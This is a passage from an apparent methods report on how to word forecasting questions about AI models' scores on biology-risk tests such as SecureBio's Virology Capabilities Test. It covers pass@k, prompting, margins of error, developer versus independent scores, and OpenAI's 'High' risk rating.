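Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If a model makes ten attempts and gets two right, there are 252 ways to choose five of the attempts, and 56 of those contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A common shortcut treats 20% as the model's exact success rate and calculates 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, which is too low on average. Two evaluators using different formulas could therefore report figures 11 points apart from the same ten attempts.

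Majority voting makes a model's answers more consistent, but not always more accurate. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a two-option question correctly. If it makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least three are right is 0.6^5 + 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2, or about 68%. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its chance to about 32%. On a test split equally between 60% and 40% questions, the average score is 50% with or without voting.

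This may be why voting has a mixed record in biology. It helped small agents trained on literature and DNA questions to beat human experts. But in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found that majority votes did no better than single answers on a set of multiple-choice biology questions.

Voting could help more on VCT, where a model can give many different wrong answers. Suppose it picks the right set of statements in 40% of attempts and each of six wrong sets in 10%. Most single attempts would fail, but with enough attempts the most common answer would almost always be the right one.

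### When extra attempts should count

Meta's safety report on a coding model used pass@10 for hacking tasks and average scores for biology. Meta reasoned that hacking attempts clearly succeed or fail, that there are often several ways to succeed, and that real attackers can try again. An attacker who gets into a computer on the seventh attempt knows it worked, and the six failures may have done the attacker little harm.

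Software can check whether a set of DNA fragments would join into the intended sequence, so an agent can discard bad designs before anyone orders DNA. Advice on a failed experiment is harder to check. If a model gives ten different explanations and one is right, a pass@10 score counts that as a success, but a scientist may have to repeat the experiment several times to find out which one is right.

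Pass@k can reward guessing on multiple-choice tests. With five options and ten attempts, a model that picks at random has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of choosing the right option at least once. VCT's multiple-response format reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If every question had five statements, random selections would score about 28% on pass@10, above the virologists' average of 22.1%. This matters because automatically marked question tests are so common. Ho and Berg found that they made up around 40% of Anthropic's biorisk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

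Best-of-n is the better measure when a person, another model or a program has to choose between answers, and the score depends on how well the selector chooses. If a model has a 20% chance of being right on each attempt, at least one of five attempts is right 67% of the time. If the selector picks a right answer in 60% of those cases, the best-of-5 score is about 40%, compared with 20% for pass@1 and 67% for pass@5.

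### Reasoning effort and prompts

Many models can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. More effort generally raises scores and costs, according to the International Network, but the gain varies by subject. The public version of o3 gained 12 points on ARC Prize's puzzles between low and medium effort. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 models also improved on a hacking test with more reasoning. R&D World reports a smaller gain for GPT-5.6 Sol on a coding test, from 88.8 to 91.9, in a mode that divides the work among several agents. None of these tests involves biology, so they are a poor guide to how much VCT scores would rise with more effort.

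GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT when SecureBio ran it at the "xhigh" effort setting. Ordinary users may choose a lower one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, Plus and Pro subscribers got a slider for how much effort ChatGPT puts into a response. A milestone about what models can do should use the highest public setting, while one about typical use could name the default. The criterion should name the company as well as the setting, since "high" may not mean the same thing at different companies.

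The company that hosts a downloadable model can also affect its abilities. Some hosts store a model's weights less precisely to save money, and the International Network warns that two hosts may offer the same model with materially different abilities. Evaluators should therefore name the host.

The prompt also affects the score. The six general prompts that Meta tried on VCT had similar effects on ProtocolQA and two other SecureBio tests, HPCT and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which covers common laboratory methods.

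| Test | Lowest score | Score with no general prompt | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (text-only) | 20.2% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| HPCT | 28.9% | 31.4% | 34.0% |
| MBCT | 28.8% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 48.6% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

Neither of the elaborate prompts gave the best score on any test. One told the model to act as a panel of three famous experts, and the other told it to brainstorm observations before answering. The best score on HPCT came from a single sentence telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step. Human experts scored 31% on that test. The model scored higher than they did with three of the six prompts and lower with the other three.

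An evaluator who tries many prompts on a test and keeps the best may end up with one that happens to suit those questions. To prevent this, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to tune the prompt and the rest for the final score. On VCT that would leave between 64 and 97 questions, and a score based on a quarter of the questions has about twice the margin of error. It would be better to tune the prompt on a similar test, such as MBCT, and keep all 322 VCT questions for the score. SecureBio also keeps some questions for each of its tests entirely private and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the questions it shares.

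### Whose elicitation counts

A skilled team with a large budget can get more out of a model than a beginner can. A forecasting question therefore has to specify whose efforts count, based on the danger it is meant to track. The security nonprofit NTI (2026) argues that to infer a change in biological risk from a test score, people must specify who the attacker is, where they would use the model and which step it would help them complete.

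Meta assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test what further training could add. Wallace and colleagues did test this, and their further-trained version of a downloadable OpenAI model scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Further-trained versions should count towards a milestone about well-resourced groups, provided that nobody trained them on the test's questions. For a milestone about beginners, they should count only if they are easy to download.

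*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study, examined how much LLMs help beginners. Its 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten of them, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered written and multiple-choice questions, switching between internet access alone and internet access with LLMs. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each usually did one long coding task, either with or without LLMs. The tasks came from eight tests, with time limits of 90 minutes to 13 hours. Participants with LLMs could consult several models from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

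LLMs raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.5. The study's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On VCT, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with LLMs, while experts scored 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the novices had up to 90 minutes.

Models often did better without the novices.

| Test | Novices with LLMs | Models alone | Experts |
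|---|---|---|---|
| MBCT | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) | No figure |
| HPCT | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) | No figure |

On VCT, the novices scored 27.7%, 16 points below the 43.8% that SecureBio measured for o3, one of the models they could use. The comparison is rough because the novices answered only 60 of the questions, but they would probably have scored higher by copying o3's answers.

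Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, is the main exception. But a few participants found its questions online, and the models seem to have answered without web access, so this result is weak evidence that the novices improved on the models' answers.

Each novice was in effect the selector in a best-of-n test, and novices did not select very well. About 83% of those with LLMs tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score better. This could change as people get used to working with LLMs, or if a model became better at explaining why its answer is right.

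If a VCT milestone were set at 35%, o3 alone would have met it, but the novices using LLMs would not have. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, concludes that model ability alone doesn't determine risk. This is a good reason to ask a separate forecasting question about novices. But for early warning, testing the model alone seems better, because it is much quicker and a more skilled user could get close to the model's own score. Human trials also go out of date quickly, and the models in this one were many months old by the time it came out.

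### What the ± in a score covers

SecureBio reported GPT-5.5's VCT score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, averaged over at least ten runs (complete passes through the test). The report doesn't define the ±, but it is far too small to include the uncertainty that comes from the limited number of questions.

VCT's 322 questions are a sample of the virology problems it could have included. The standard error is the typical distance between a model's score on such a sample and its score on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For a score p on N questions, it is about √(p(1 − p)/N). GPT-5.5 scored 52% on VCT, so its standard error is about √(0.52 × 0.48/322), or 2.8 percentage points, which is more than nine times SecureBio's figure.

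The same is true of GPT-5.5's scores on the other SecureBio tests. The question counts for HPCT and MBCT below come from Meta.

| Test | Questions | Score | SecureBio's ± | Standard error from the number of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 322 | 52.0% | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| MBCT | 200 | 56.2% | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| HPCT | 100 | 64.7% | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| World Class Bio | 96 | 53.2% | 0.6 | 5.1 |

HPCT has the smallest ± figure despite having only 100 questions, so SecureBio's ± figures almost certainly cover only the variation between runs on the same questions. If they are one standard error, a single run of GPT-5.5 on VCT typically differs from the average by about 0.95 points (0.3 × √10).

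More runs reduce this variation but can't make up for a shortage of questions. Going from one run to ten only lowers the combined standard error on VCT from about 2.8 to 2.6 points. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 2,500 questions.

Meta's reported margin covers both sources of error. Its method, called a bootstrap, draws a random sample from the test's questions, with repeats allowed, and then a random sample of the model's answers to each. Meta repeats this 1,000 times and uses the spread of the resulting scores to calculate a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. Meta's model scored 23.8% ± 6.2% on VCT's 101 text-only questions. This margin and SecureBio's ± 0.3 measure different things, so the larger figure doesn't show that Meta tested its model carelessly.

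The relevant margin of error depends on the forecasting question. If the question is whether a model will score 50% on VCT, the 322 test questions are fixed, so only variation between runs can mislead the resolver. Suppose a model's long-run average is 49.5%. With the variation estimated above, a single run would reach 50% about 30% of the time, but an average of ten runs would do so about 5% of the time.

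If the question is whether a model is better than virologists at troubleshooting, the larger error matters too, as the novice study shows. Its design implies about 60 VCT answers from novices with LLMs, which gives their 27.7% score a standard error of nearly six points. Their 5.5-point lead over the experts could easily be chance, but their lead of more than 22 points over novices without LLMs is much harder to explain that way.

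Comparisons between two models are more precise than these figures suggest if both models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so part of the error cancels out.

### The best of many scores

A question about whether "any model" will reach a threshold depends on the highest of many scores, and the highest score is likely to be partly due to luck. SecureBio's public dashboard covers models from nine companies, so there are many chances for a lucky result.

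Suppose ten models each have a long-run average of 49% on VCT, and an evaluator runs each of them once. Each model has about a 15% chance of reaching 50%. The chance that at least one of the ten reaches 50% is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80%, and the top score would be about 50.5% on average. If the evaluator averages ten runs per model instead, the chance that any model's average reaches 50% falls below 1%.

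Choosing the best of several prompts has a similar effect. If Meta's six prompts were equally good and it ran each one seven times on VCT's text-only questions, chance could put the best one up to two points above the average. The actual gap was 1.8 points. However, Meta's main results with no general prompt were within half a point of its earlier scores on all three SecureBio tests. Unless Meta reused the same answers, the advantage of using no general prompt was probably at least partly real.

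The simplest remedy is to run the winner again and count only the new runs, because luck in the first set won't carry over. Rerunning doesn't help if the evaluator tuned the prompt to the test's own questions, so the prompt should come from elsewhere.

The bias runs in the opposite direction when the threshold is the previous record. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored all previously tested models on three of its four knowledge tests. Each old record was the highest of many scores, so luck had probably made it slightly harder to beat.

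### Wording for attempts and margins

For a milestone on a fixed test, the following wording covers attempts, effort and luck. The 65% and the one-point margin are placeholders:

In each run, the model gets one attempt at every question. The score is the average of at least ten runs with the same prompt. The evaluator must choose the prompt without using this test's questions. The model must use the highest reasoning effort available to the public. Majority votes and pass@k scores do not count. The milestone is a score of 65% or more. If the score is between 65% and 66%, or if the evaluator tested several versions of the model and picked the best, the evaluator must run that version ten more times and count only the new runs.

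The one-point margin is about three times SecureBio's ± for GPT-5.5. A model with more variable answers would need a wider margin.

A claim that AI has overtaken human experts needs a stricter rule:

> The evaluator must publish a 95% confidence interval for the model's score minus the experts' score. The interval must allow for the limited number of test questions and experts, and for variation between runs. The forecasting question resolves Yes only if the whole interval is above zero.

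For a task with a reliable automatic check, pass@k is reasonable if the criterion specifies k and the number of attempts used to estimate the score. For example, it could require pass@5 to be estimated from at least 20 attempts per task.

At the earlier estimate of about $130 a run, ten runs of VCT would cost about $1,300, and a second set would double that. An evaluator may decide that a forecasting question isn't worth the expense, so the criterion should specify what happens if nobody does the extra runs. Keeping the first score is probably the fairest default.

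## Choosing between developer-reported and independent scores

A forecasting question can rely on scores from the company that built a model or from an outside evaluator, and these can differ widely. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that o3 had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. A question on whether o3 would reach 20% would have resolved Yes with the developer's score and No with the independent one.

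### Why o3 had two FrontierMath scores

Epoch AI suggested that its o3 score might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a better scaffold, gave the model more computing power, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI's score came from a set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290. The public o3 was also not the model OpenAI had tested in December.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. Epoch AI's 10% corresponds to 29 correct answers out of 290. Even if the later set included all 180 earlier problems, and all 29 correct answers were to those problems, the public o3 would have scored only 16% on the earlier set. Most of the remaining nine points must come from the model, the scaffold or the computing power used, but the two scores don't show how much each contributed.

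Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath and had access to its problems and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch AI held back. This is a good reason to prefer an outside score, but it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. The public version's 10% score is weak evidence that it didn't, because training on the answers would probably have raised that score too.

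Each score could be accurate for the test setup that produced it. So could o3's scores of 59% and 44% on VCT, which came from different answer formats. A resolver with two conflicting scores should compare the test conditions before suspecting either side of dishonesty.

### What each side does better

Developers can test a model months before anyone else, and they can remove its safeguards or train it further to see what it could do. OpenAI tried custom training, scaffolds and prompts for its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), and still described the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities. Outsiders can't retrain a closed model this way unless its developer lets them. Developers also know which tools and settings suit their models, and are likely to be the first to notice when a scaffold they built isn't working.

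Outside evaluators can use one method for every company's models, which makes their scores better for comparing models. They also have no product to sell. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own industry body, lists independence of method and extra expertise among the benefits of outside assessment in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), though it recommends such assessments only "where appropriate".

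Outside evaluators have interests too, though these seem weaker than a developer's stake in its own product. A biosecurity nonprofit may get more attention and donations when AI models look dangerous, and any evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with its developer.

Independent scores can also go unnoticed. Binksmith and colleagues ran a survey on AI progress and told respondents that the best score on Cybench, a hacking test, was 35%. They learned later that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for o1. A question writer should check what outside evaluators have published before setting a threshold, because the milestone may already have been met.

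### A developer's bias can run either way

High scores help sell a model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites cases where AI companies tried several versions of a model to get a good result on a particular test, or compared their models' scores with outdated scores from competitors. These cases come from tests of general ability, but a company that sells its model to biologists would have the same temptation on a biology test.

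A company has lighter safety duties when its model scores low on dangerous skills. If a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires strong safeguards against misuse before release, and tighter security against theft. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be good enough. A company could avoid these requirements, at least for a while, by testing a model half-heartedly or publishing only the scores it got with safeguards on.

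Forecasters may overestimate the second bias. Epoch AI reviewed the same survey, which had 421 respondents. The median forecast for the best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 62%, but the actual score was 82%. Many of those who explained their forecasts had expected AI companies to avoid reporting high hacking scores. The evidence is modest because it comes from one year and a few dozen written explanations, and because many respondents had also failed to extrapolate the existing trend.

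Selective publication can still distort a forecasting question. Suppose a new model has a 60% chance of being able to pass a milestone. Its developer would publish a passing score 70% of the time and a failing score 90% of the time, and the question resolves No if no score appears. The chance of a Yes is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. If the developer publishes nothing, the chance that the model can pass rises from 60% to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%, yet the question resolves No.

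If an outside evaluator published 90% of its results, regardless of what they showed, the chance of a Yes would rise to 54%. A missing score from that evaluator would leave the estimate of the model's ability at 60%.

### The STREAM standard's three elicitation items

STREAM is a checklist of what a developer should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, including three items on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies. It measures the quality of the reporting, so a badly designed test can still get full marks if the developer describes it well.

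| Item | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Name the versions tested, and state whether any was identical to the released model and which had reduced safeguards | If the released model wasn't tested, also estimate how its abilities differ |
| Active safeguards | State which safeguards were on in each test and whether testers tried to get past them | Also describe how hard they tried, or explain why they didn't |
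| Techniques | List the prompting, sampling, tools, scaffold and any further training | Also give details such as how testers designed the prompts, what training data they used and the limits on time or text |

Removing safeguards doesn't always raise a score. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the training that removed them had damaged the model. Ideally, a developer would test both versions.

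Whether a score counts can depend on the description of the techniques used to get it. Binksmith and colleagues rejected o3's score of 71.7% on a programming test because they understood it to be the best of five attempts, and their question allowed only one.

Some test details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report and give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which would then publicly confirm that the testing was sound. A resolution criterion could accept that confirmation in place of the missing details.

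### What three reports left out

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports gave some basic information about elicitation, but none gave full details for any test. Reed and colleagues suggest that the companies may have feared that more detail would help attackers or give away commercially valuable methods.

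OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 STREAM items that applied to its version of ProtocolQA, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions in the same report. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. For VCT, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human score, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human score but no confidence intervals.

All three scorers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that others could reasonably disagree with some of their marks. They sent the companies their assessments before finalising them. The reports predate the standard, so the companies had not agreed to follow it when they wrote them. The reports were among the most detailed available at the time, which suggests that other companies disclosed less.

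No later STREAM scoring seems to have appeared, although other reviews cover some of the same topics. A table from late 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compares eight companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all ran their final safety tests on the version they released. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the institute's elicitation details include tools, scaffolds, reasoning mode and variants trained to be helpful without refusing. For GPT-5, its only example of elicitation is the setting for how much the model writes, and for Grok 4 it lists no elicitation details on biology.

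The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) then ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with outside testers. This is encouraging, but the ranking doesn't establish whether OpenAI's reports would now get full credit on the three elicitation items. The problem also extends beyond biology. *Evaluation Cards*, a study of 101,843 results on 635 AI tests, found systematic gaps in how people report results.

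A question writer can reasonably require the STREAM minimum on all three items. Requiring full credit on techniques would have ruled out every score in the three reports from spring 2025, so a question could resolve No because of poor documentation.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

Outside evaluators have begun to write rules for themselves. SecureBio belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, and helped to write its AEF-1 standard. In its account of how it meets that standard, SecureBio makes these commitments:

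- It asks for versions as close as possible to the planned release, and for others without safeguards. If its access isn't good enough to judge the model, it will say so in public.
- It sometimes takes money from companies to cover the cost of testing, but never on terms that depend on the result. It discloses whether it was paid.
- It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports.
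- It discloses the tests, scaffolds, tools and settings it used, and how long it had access.
- Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information. They can't have a result removed because it makes the model look bad.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in some ways. It withholds the answers to its private tests from companies, forbids them to train on any of its questions, and publishes corrections when it finds mistakes. It also reports only overall scores, so that companies can't work out which questions to practise, but this means a resolver can't recalculate a disputed score question by question and has to trust SecureBio's total.

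These commitments can't force a company to cooperate. An evaluator can ask for a model without safeguards, but the developer decides whether to provide it and for how long. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for only a week, and it depends on developers for information about launch settings.

The same dependence exists outside biology. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by the evaluator METR, describes some of METR's tests of AI autonomy as partnerships with developers. METR dates its report on GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI gave the model to its first customers. Finishing the report by then would have been very hard without early access.

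After a public release, evaluators can pay for the same service as everyone else and publish whatever they find, though they still can't switch off the safeguards. Independent scores are therefore strongest for questions about what the public can use. For questions about unreleased or safeguards-off models, an "independent" score is better described as a joint product, because the evaluator chooses the method but depends on the developer for access.

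### SecureBio's dashboard as a resolution source

SecureBio's public dashboard is the most convenient source for a VCT milestone. According to SecureBio, the dashboard covers more than three years of models on over a dozen measures, including tests of safeguards. A resolver can look up a score there in a minute or two, within the 15 minutes Metaculus allows.

SecureBio calculates all the scores with the same process and settings, which removes many of the differences that confused the o3 comparisons. Some remain because some models refuse more than others and companies don't all provide the same variants. Identical settings may also suit one company's models better than another's. The dashboard is a fair way to compare models, but it may understate the best that a particular model can do.

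The dashboard's coverage is good but depends on what SecureBio chooses to include. SecureBio adds new models, tests and analyses as they come out, but its announcement doesn't set a deadline for testing a new model. If a small company released a very capable model and SecureBio didn't test it, a question based on the dashboard would resolve as if that model didn't exist.

Scores on a live page can also change. If SecureBio corrected the answers to two of VCT's 322 questions, a model's score could move by about 0.6 percentage points, enough to reverse a close result.

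The dashboard's Bio Capabilities Index is a riskier basis for a milestone than a score on a single named test. It combines many tests into a single number, using the same method as an Epoch AI index that estimates test difficulty and model ability together. New results can therefore change the estimates for older models. A model could pass a threshold on the index in March and fall below it in June without being tested again.

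SecureBio could also close the dashboard, or stop running a test once most models do well on it. The announcement mentions watching for tests that have saturated, which makes the second possibility realistic for a question that runs for several years. This clause deals with both revision and closure:

> The resolver uses the score on SecureBio's dashboard at noon UTC on the closing date and saves a copy of the page. Corrections count only if SecureBio publishes them within the next 14 days. If the dashboard is unavailable, the resolver uses the most recent archived copy from before the closing date.

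The 14-day period is a placeholder, and a longer one would catch more mistakes but make forecasters wait longer. With this clause, the dashboard seems a better source than developers' reports for most questions about public models, mainly because one organisation scores all the models by the same rule.

### The question about OpenAI's "High" rating

The Metaculus question on OpenAI's "High" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats opened on 4 December 2024 and closed at the end of 2025. Resolution depended on the company's own judgement of a model's "pre-mitigation" score, meaning its score before safeguards. OpenAI later changed its ratings, complicating a question that had looked easy to resolve because the company published them with its major models.

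When the question opened, OpenAI had four risk categories, including CBRN, on a scale from "low" to "critical". It replaced them on 15 April 2025 (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI kept biological and chemical threats together in one category, moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of subjects for further research, and dropped persuasion from the framework. The new framework had only two levels, High and Critical.

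The definition of High also changed. A model used to qualify if it could help an expert develop a new kind of threat, or help someone with basic training create a CBRN threat. Now it must give people with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Helping experts develop new threats is now part of the definition of Critical, but only if the threats are highly dangerous.

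In May, Binksmith and colleagues, who had written the question for their survey, announced that they would resolve it as ambiguous because the category it used no longer existed. By then, OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High even on the new scale. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's executives expected upcoming models to reach High.

On 17 July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI decided to treat it as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. That announcement doesn't quite match the question:

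| What the question required | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|
| A rating for CBRN threats | A rating for biological and chemical threats only |
| A pre-mitigation score | A capability level, with safeguards assessed separately |
| A report that a system scored High or above | A decision to treat a system as High without definitive evidence |

The survey's organisers changed their minds, and the question resolved Yes in the final results that Epoch AI published. The median forecast had been 30%. Epoch AI cited a later model, GPT-5.2, as seeming to have met the old definition. The persuasion question had no successor category, and the organisers gave it no result.

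Metaculus had a copy of the same question. Nine forecasters there put the chance at 40% in July 2025. In July 2026, more than six months after the question closed, Metaculus still showed a 10% chance and no outcome. The low figure may mean that forecasters expected a strict reading of the question, or it may just be an old forecast that they stopped updating. Someone who correctly predicted OpenAI's announcement could have got credit in the survey but none on Metaculus.

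Two companion questions did not have this problem. They were about Medium ratings, one for cybersecurity and one for model autonomy. OpenAI's models had reached those levels before the April change, and both questions resolved Yes on Metaculus.

Yes seems the better ruling on CBRN. Under the old definition, one kind of threat was enough, so a High rating for biology would have meant a High rating for the whole category. Assessing capability and safeguards separately doesn't matter much either, because a capability level is close to what "pre-mitigation" meant. The third mismatch is harder to dismiss because a company that treats a model as High to be safe hasn't reported that the model is High, so a strict resolver could fairly have said No.

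The precaution also suggests that companies don't always prefer low ratings, since OpenAI accepted the extra duties before it had proof that they were necessary. It may simply have been cautious, or it may have thought the duties would be less of a burden than the consequences of wrongly releasing the model without safeguards. Because a developer can give a High rating before it has proof of the ability, the rating's date is a poor measure of when a model gained it.

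A newer Metaculus question uses OpenAI's new category name and asks when the company will first report that a system has "achieved" each level. It opened on 1 July 2025, 16 days before the ChatGPT agent announcement. At one point, its only forecaster expected High in April 2026. Using the new name solves the category problem, but it is unclear whether a precautionary rating counts as "achieved".

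This wording would have settled the original question:

> This question resolves Yes if OpenAI states in writing by 31 December 2025 that it rates any of its systems High or above for biological threats, either alone or in a category with other threats. A statement that OpenAI is, as a precaution, treating a system as High also counts. The rating must describe the system's abilities before safeguards. If OpenAI renames its levels, the lowest level that requires special safeguards before release counts as High. If OpenAI stops rating biological threats before making such a statement, the question is annulled.

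A question writer who wants evidence of ability instead of a policy decision could reverse the rule on precautions. The question would then probably have stayed unresolved for longer, because OpenAI would have had to declare the evidence conclusive.

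## Estimating how far each choice moves the date

A question writer can roughly estimate how many months a test condition moves a milestone by dividing its effect on the score, in points, by the number of points the best score gains each month. On VCT, the best score in SecureBio's tests rose from about 44% in April 2025 to about 61% in November 2026, a gain of 17 points in 19 months, or 0.9 points a month. A scaffold or prompt that adds five points to every model's score would bring a milestone forward by five to six months.

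By the same rule, the three-point spread between the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra would move the date by about three months, and the 3.8-point range between the prompts Meta tried would move it by about four. The effect of web access is harder to estimate. On a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge, OpenAI found that browsing added seven points to o3's score and nothing to o4-mini's. If browsing affected VCT scores similarly, allowing web access would move the date by zero to eight months.

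### How steady the pace is

| Model | Public release | VCT score (multiple-response) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | About 61% |

All of these scores are SecureBio's except perhaps the 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, which comes from *Biological weapons development*, part of TakeOverBench, a website that tracks dangerous AI abilities. The site cites an April 2025 source for its whole list, but Claude Opus 4.5 was released that November, so its score must come from somewhere else. The score is plausible, since Anthropic reports 48.3% for the later Claude Opus 4.6.

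The pace of 0.9 points a month is a rough average. The best score rose by 8 points in the 12 months before GPT-5.5 and by 9 points in the seven months after it, or 0.7 and 1.3 points a month. A five-point gain therefore takes about seven months at the earlier pace and four at the later one.

Whether progress seems to have sped up depends on which models count. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with a VCT score of 57.4%, although the public couldn't use it. With that score in place of GPT-5.5's, progress seems to have slowed down, from 1.1 points a month before April 2026 to 0.5 after it. The 19-month average is the same either way because the endpoints don't change. It seems best to base the estimate on the 19-month average and the range on the two halves, which here gives "five to six months, but possibly four to seven".

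Scores will probably also rise more slowly as they approach 100%. In April 2025 the best model gave 0.78 right answers for every wrong one, and by November 2026 the best model gave 1.56, so the odds of a right answer doubled in 19 months. If the odds keep doubling at that rate, going from 50% to 55% will take about five and a half months, but going from 80% to 85% will take nine and a half. Raising the threshold by five points therefore delays the date more when the threshold is already high.

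### Scores rise in jumps

The best score doesn't creep up by 0.9 points each month. It stays where it is until a better model appears, so a small difference may not move the date at all, or may move it by the whole gap between two releases. A question writer can check this by adding the same number of points to every model in the record and looking for the first to reach the threshold. For a threshold of 50%, the check gives these dates:

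| Points added to every score | First model to reach 50% | Actual shift | Shift by the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | None | None |
| 1 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | None | 1 month |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months | 5 to 6 months |
| 7 | o3, April 2025 | 12 months | 8 months |

The rule works well for a five-point increase but poorly for a seven-point one, which lifts o3 from 43.8% to just over 50%. o3 came out seven months before Opus 4.5. Models missing from the record could fill some of the gaps between release dates, so the true shifts may be less abrupt.

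The rule still works as an average. Since April 2026, OpenAI's best score has risen in steps of about three points, roughly ten weeks apart. A one-point difference therefore has about a one in three chance of moving an OpenAI milestone by ten weeks, and otherwise does not move it. The average shift is a little over three weeks, which matches the rule's estimate at the recent pace of 1.3 points a month.

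The steps to a future threshold are still unknown, but a straight-line forecast can be roughly corrected for them. A threshold that falls between two records is reached only when the second is set, so a straight line through the records predicts a date that is too early by about half the time between them. If the threshold is 70%, for example, the best score has nine points to go. At 0.9 points a month, that would take ten months, until September 2027, and adding five weeks for the delay moves the date to October. With the slower and faster paces, the date could fall between the summer of 2027 and early 2028.

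### When a model first reached 50%

The next table applies different rules to the same threshold. The dates are public release dates unless the rule admits models before release.

| Rule | First model known to pass | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's score, single-select | o1 | 59% | 5 December 2024 |
| Independent score, single-select | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Developer's score, text-only questions | Grok 4 | 60% or 71% | By 17 July 2025 |
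| Developer's score, multiple-response, restricted models allowed | Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | 7 April 2026 |
| Independent score, multiple-response, pre-release tests allowed | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | 2–9 April 2026 |
| Independent score, multiple-response, public models only | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | Between 9 and 30 April 2026 |
| As above, refusals counted as wrong, filters off | GPT-5.5 | 52.0% | The same |
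| As above, refusals counted as wrong, production version | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

The release date for GPT-5.5 is a range because SecureBio had the unreleased model until 9 April, and Willison (2026), a blog on software and AI, described it as generally available on 30 April.

GPT-5.5 may not have been the first model to pass in SecureBio's tests. An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, outscored each virologist on the questions that virologist answered. SecureBio's April report doesn't give Gemini's percentage in the text, but it says GPT-5.5 beat every other model tested, so Gemini scored below 52.0%. If Gemini scored 50% or 51%, all the independent dates in the table would be earlier. A resolver would need to look up that score before ruling.

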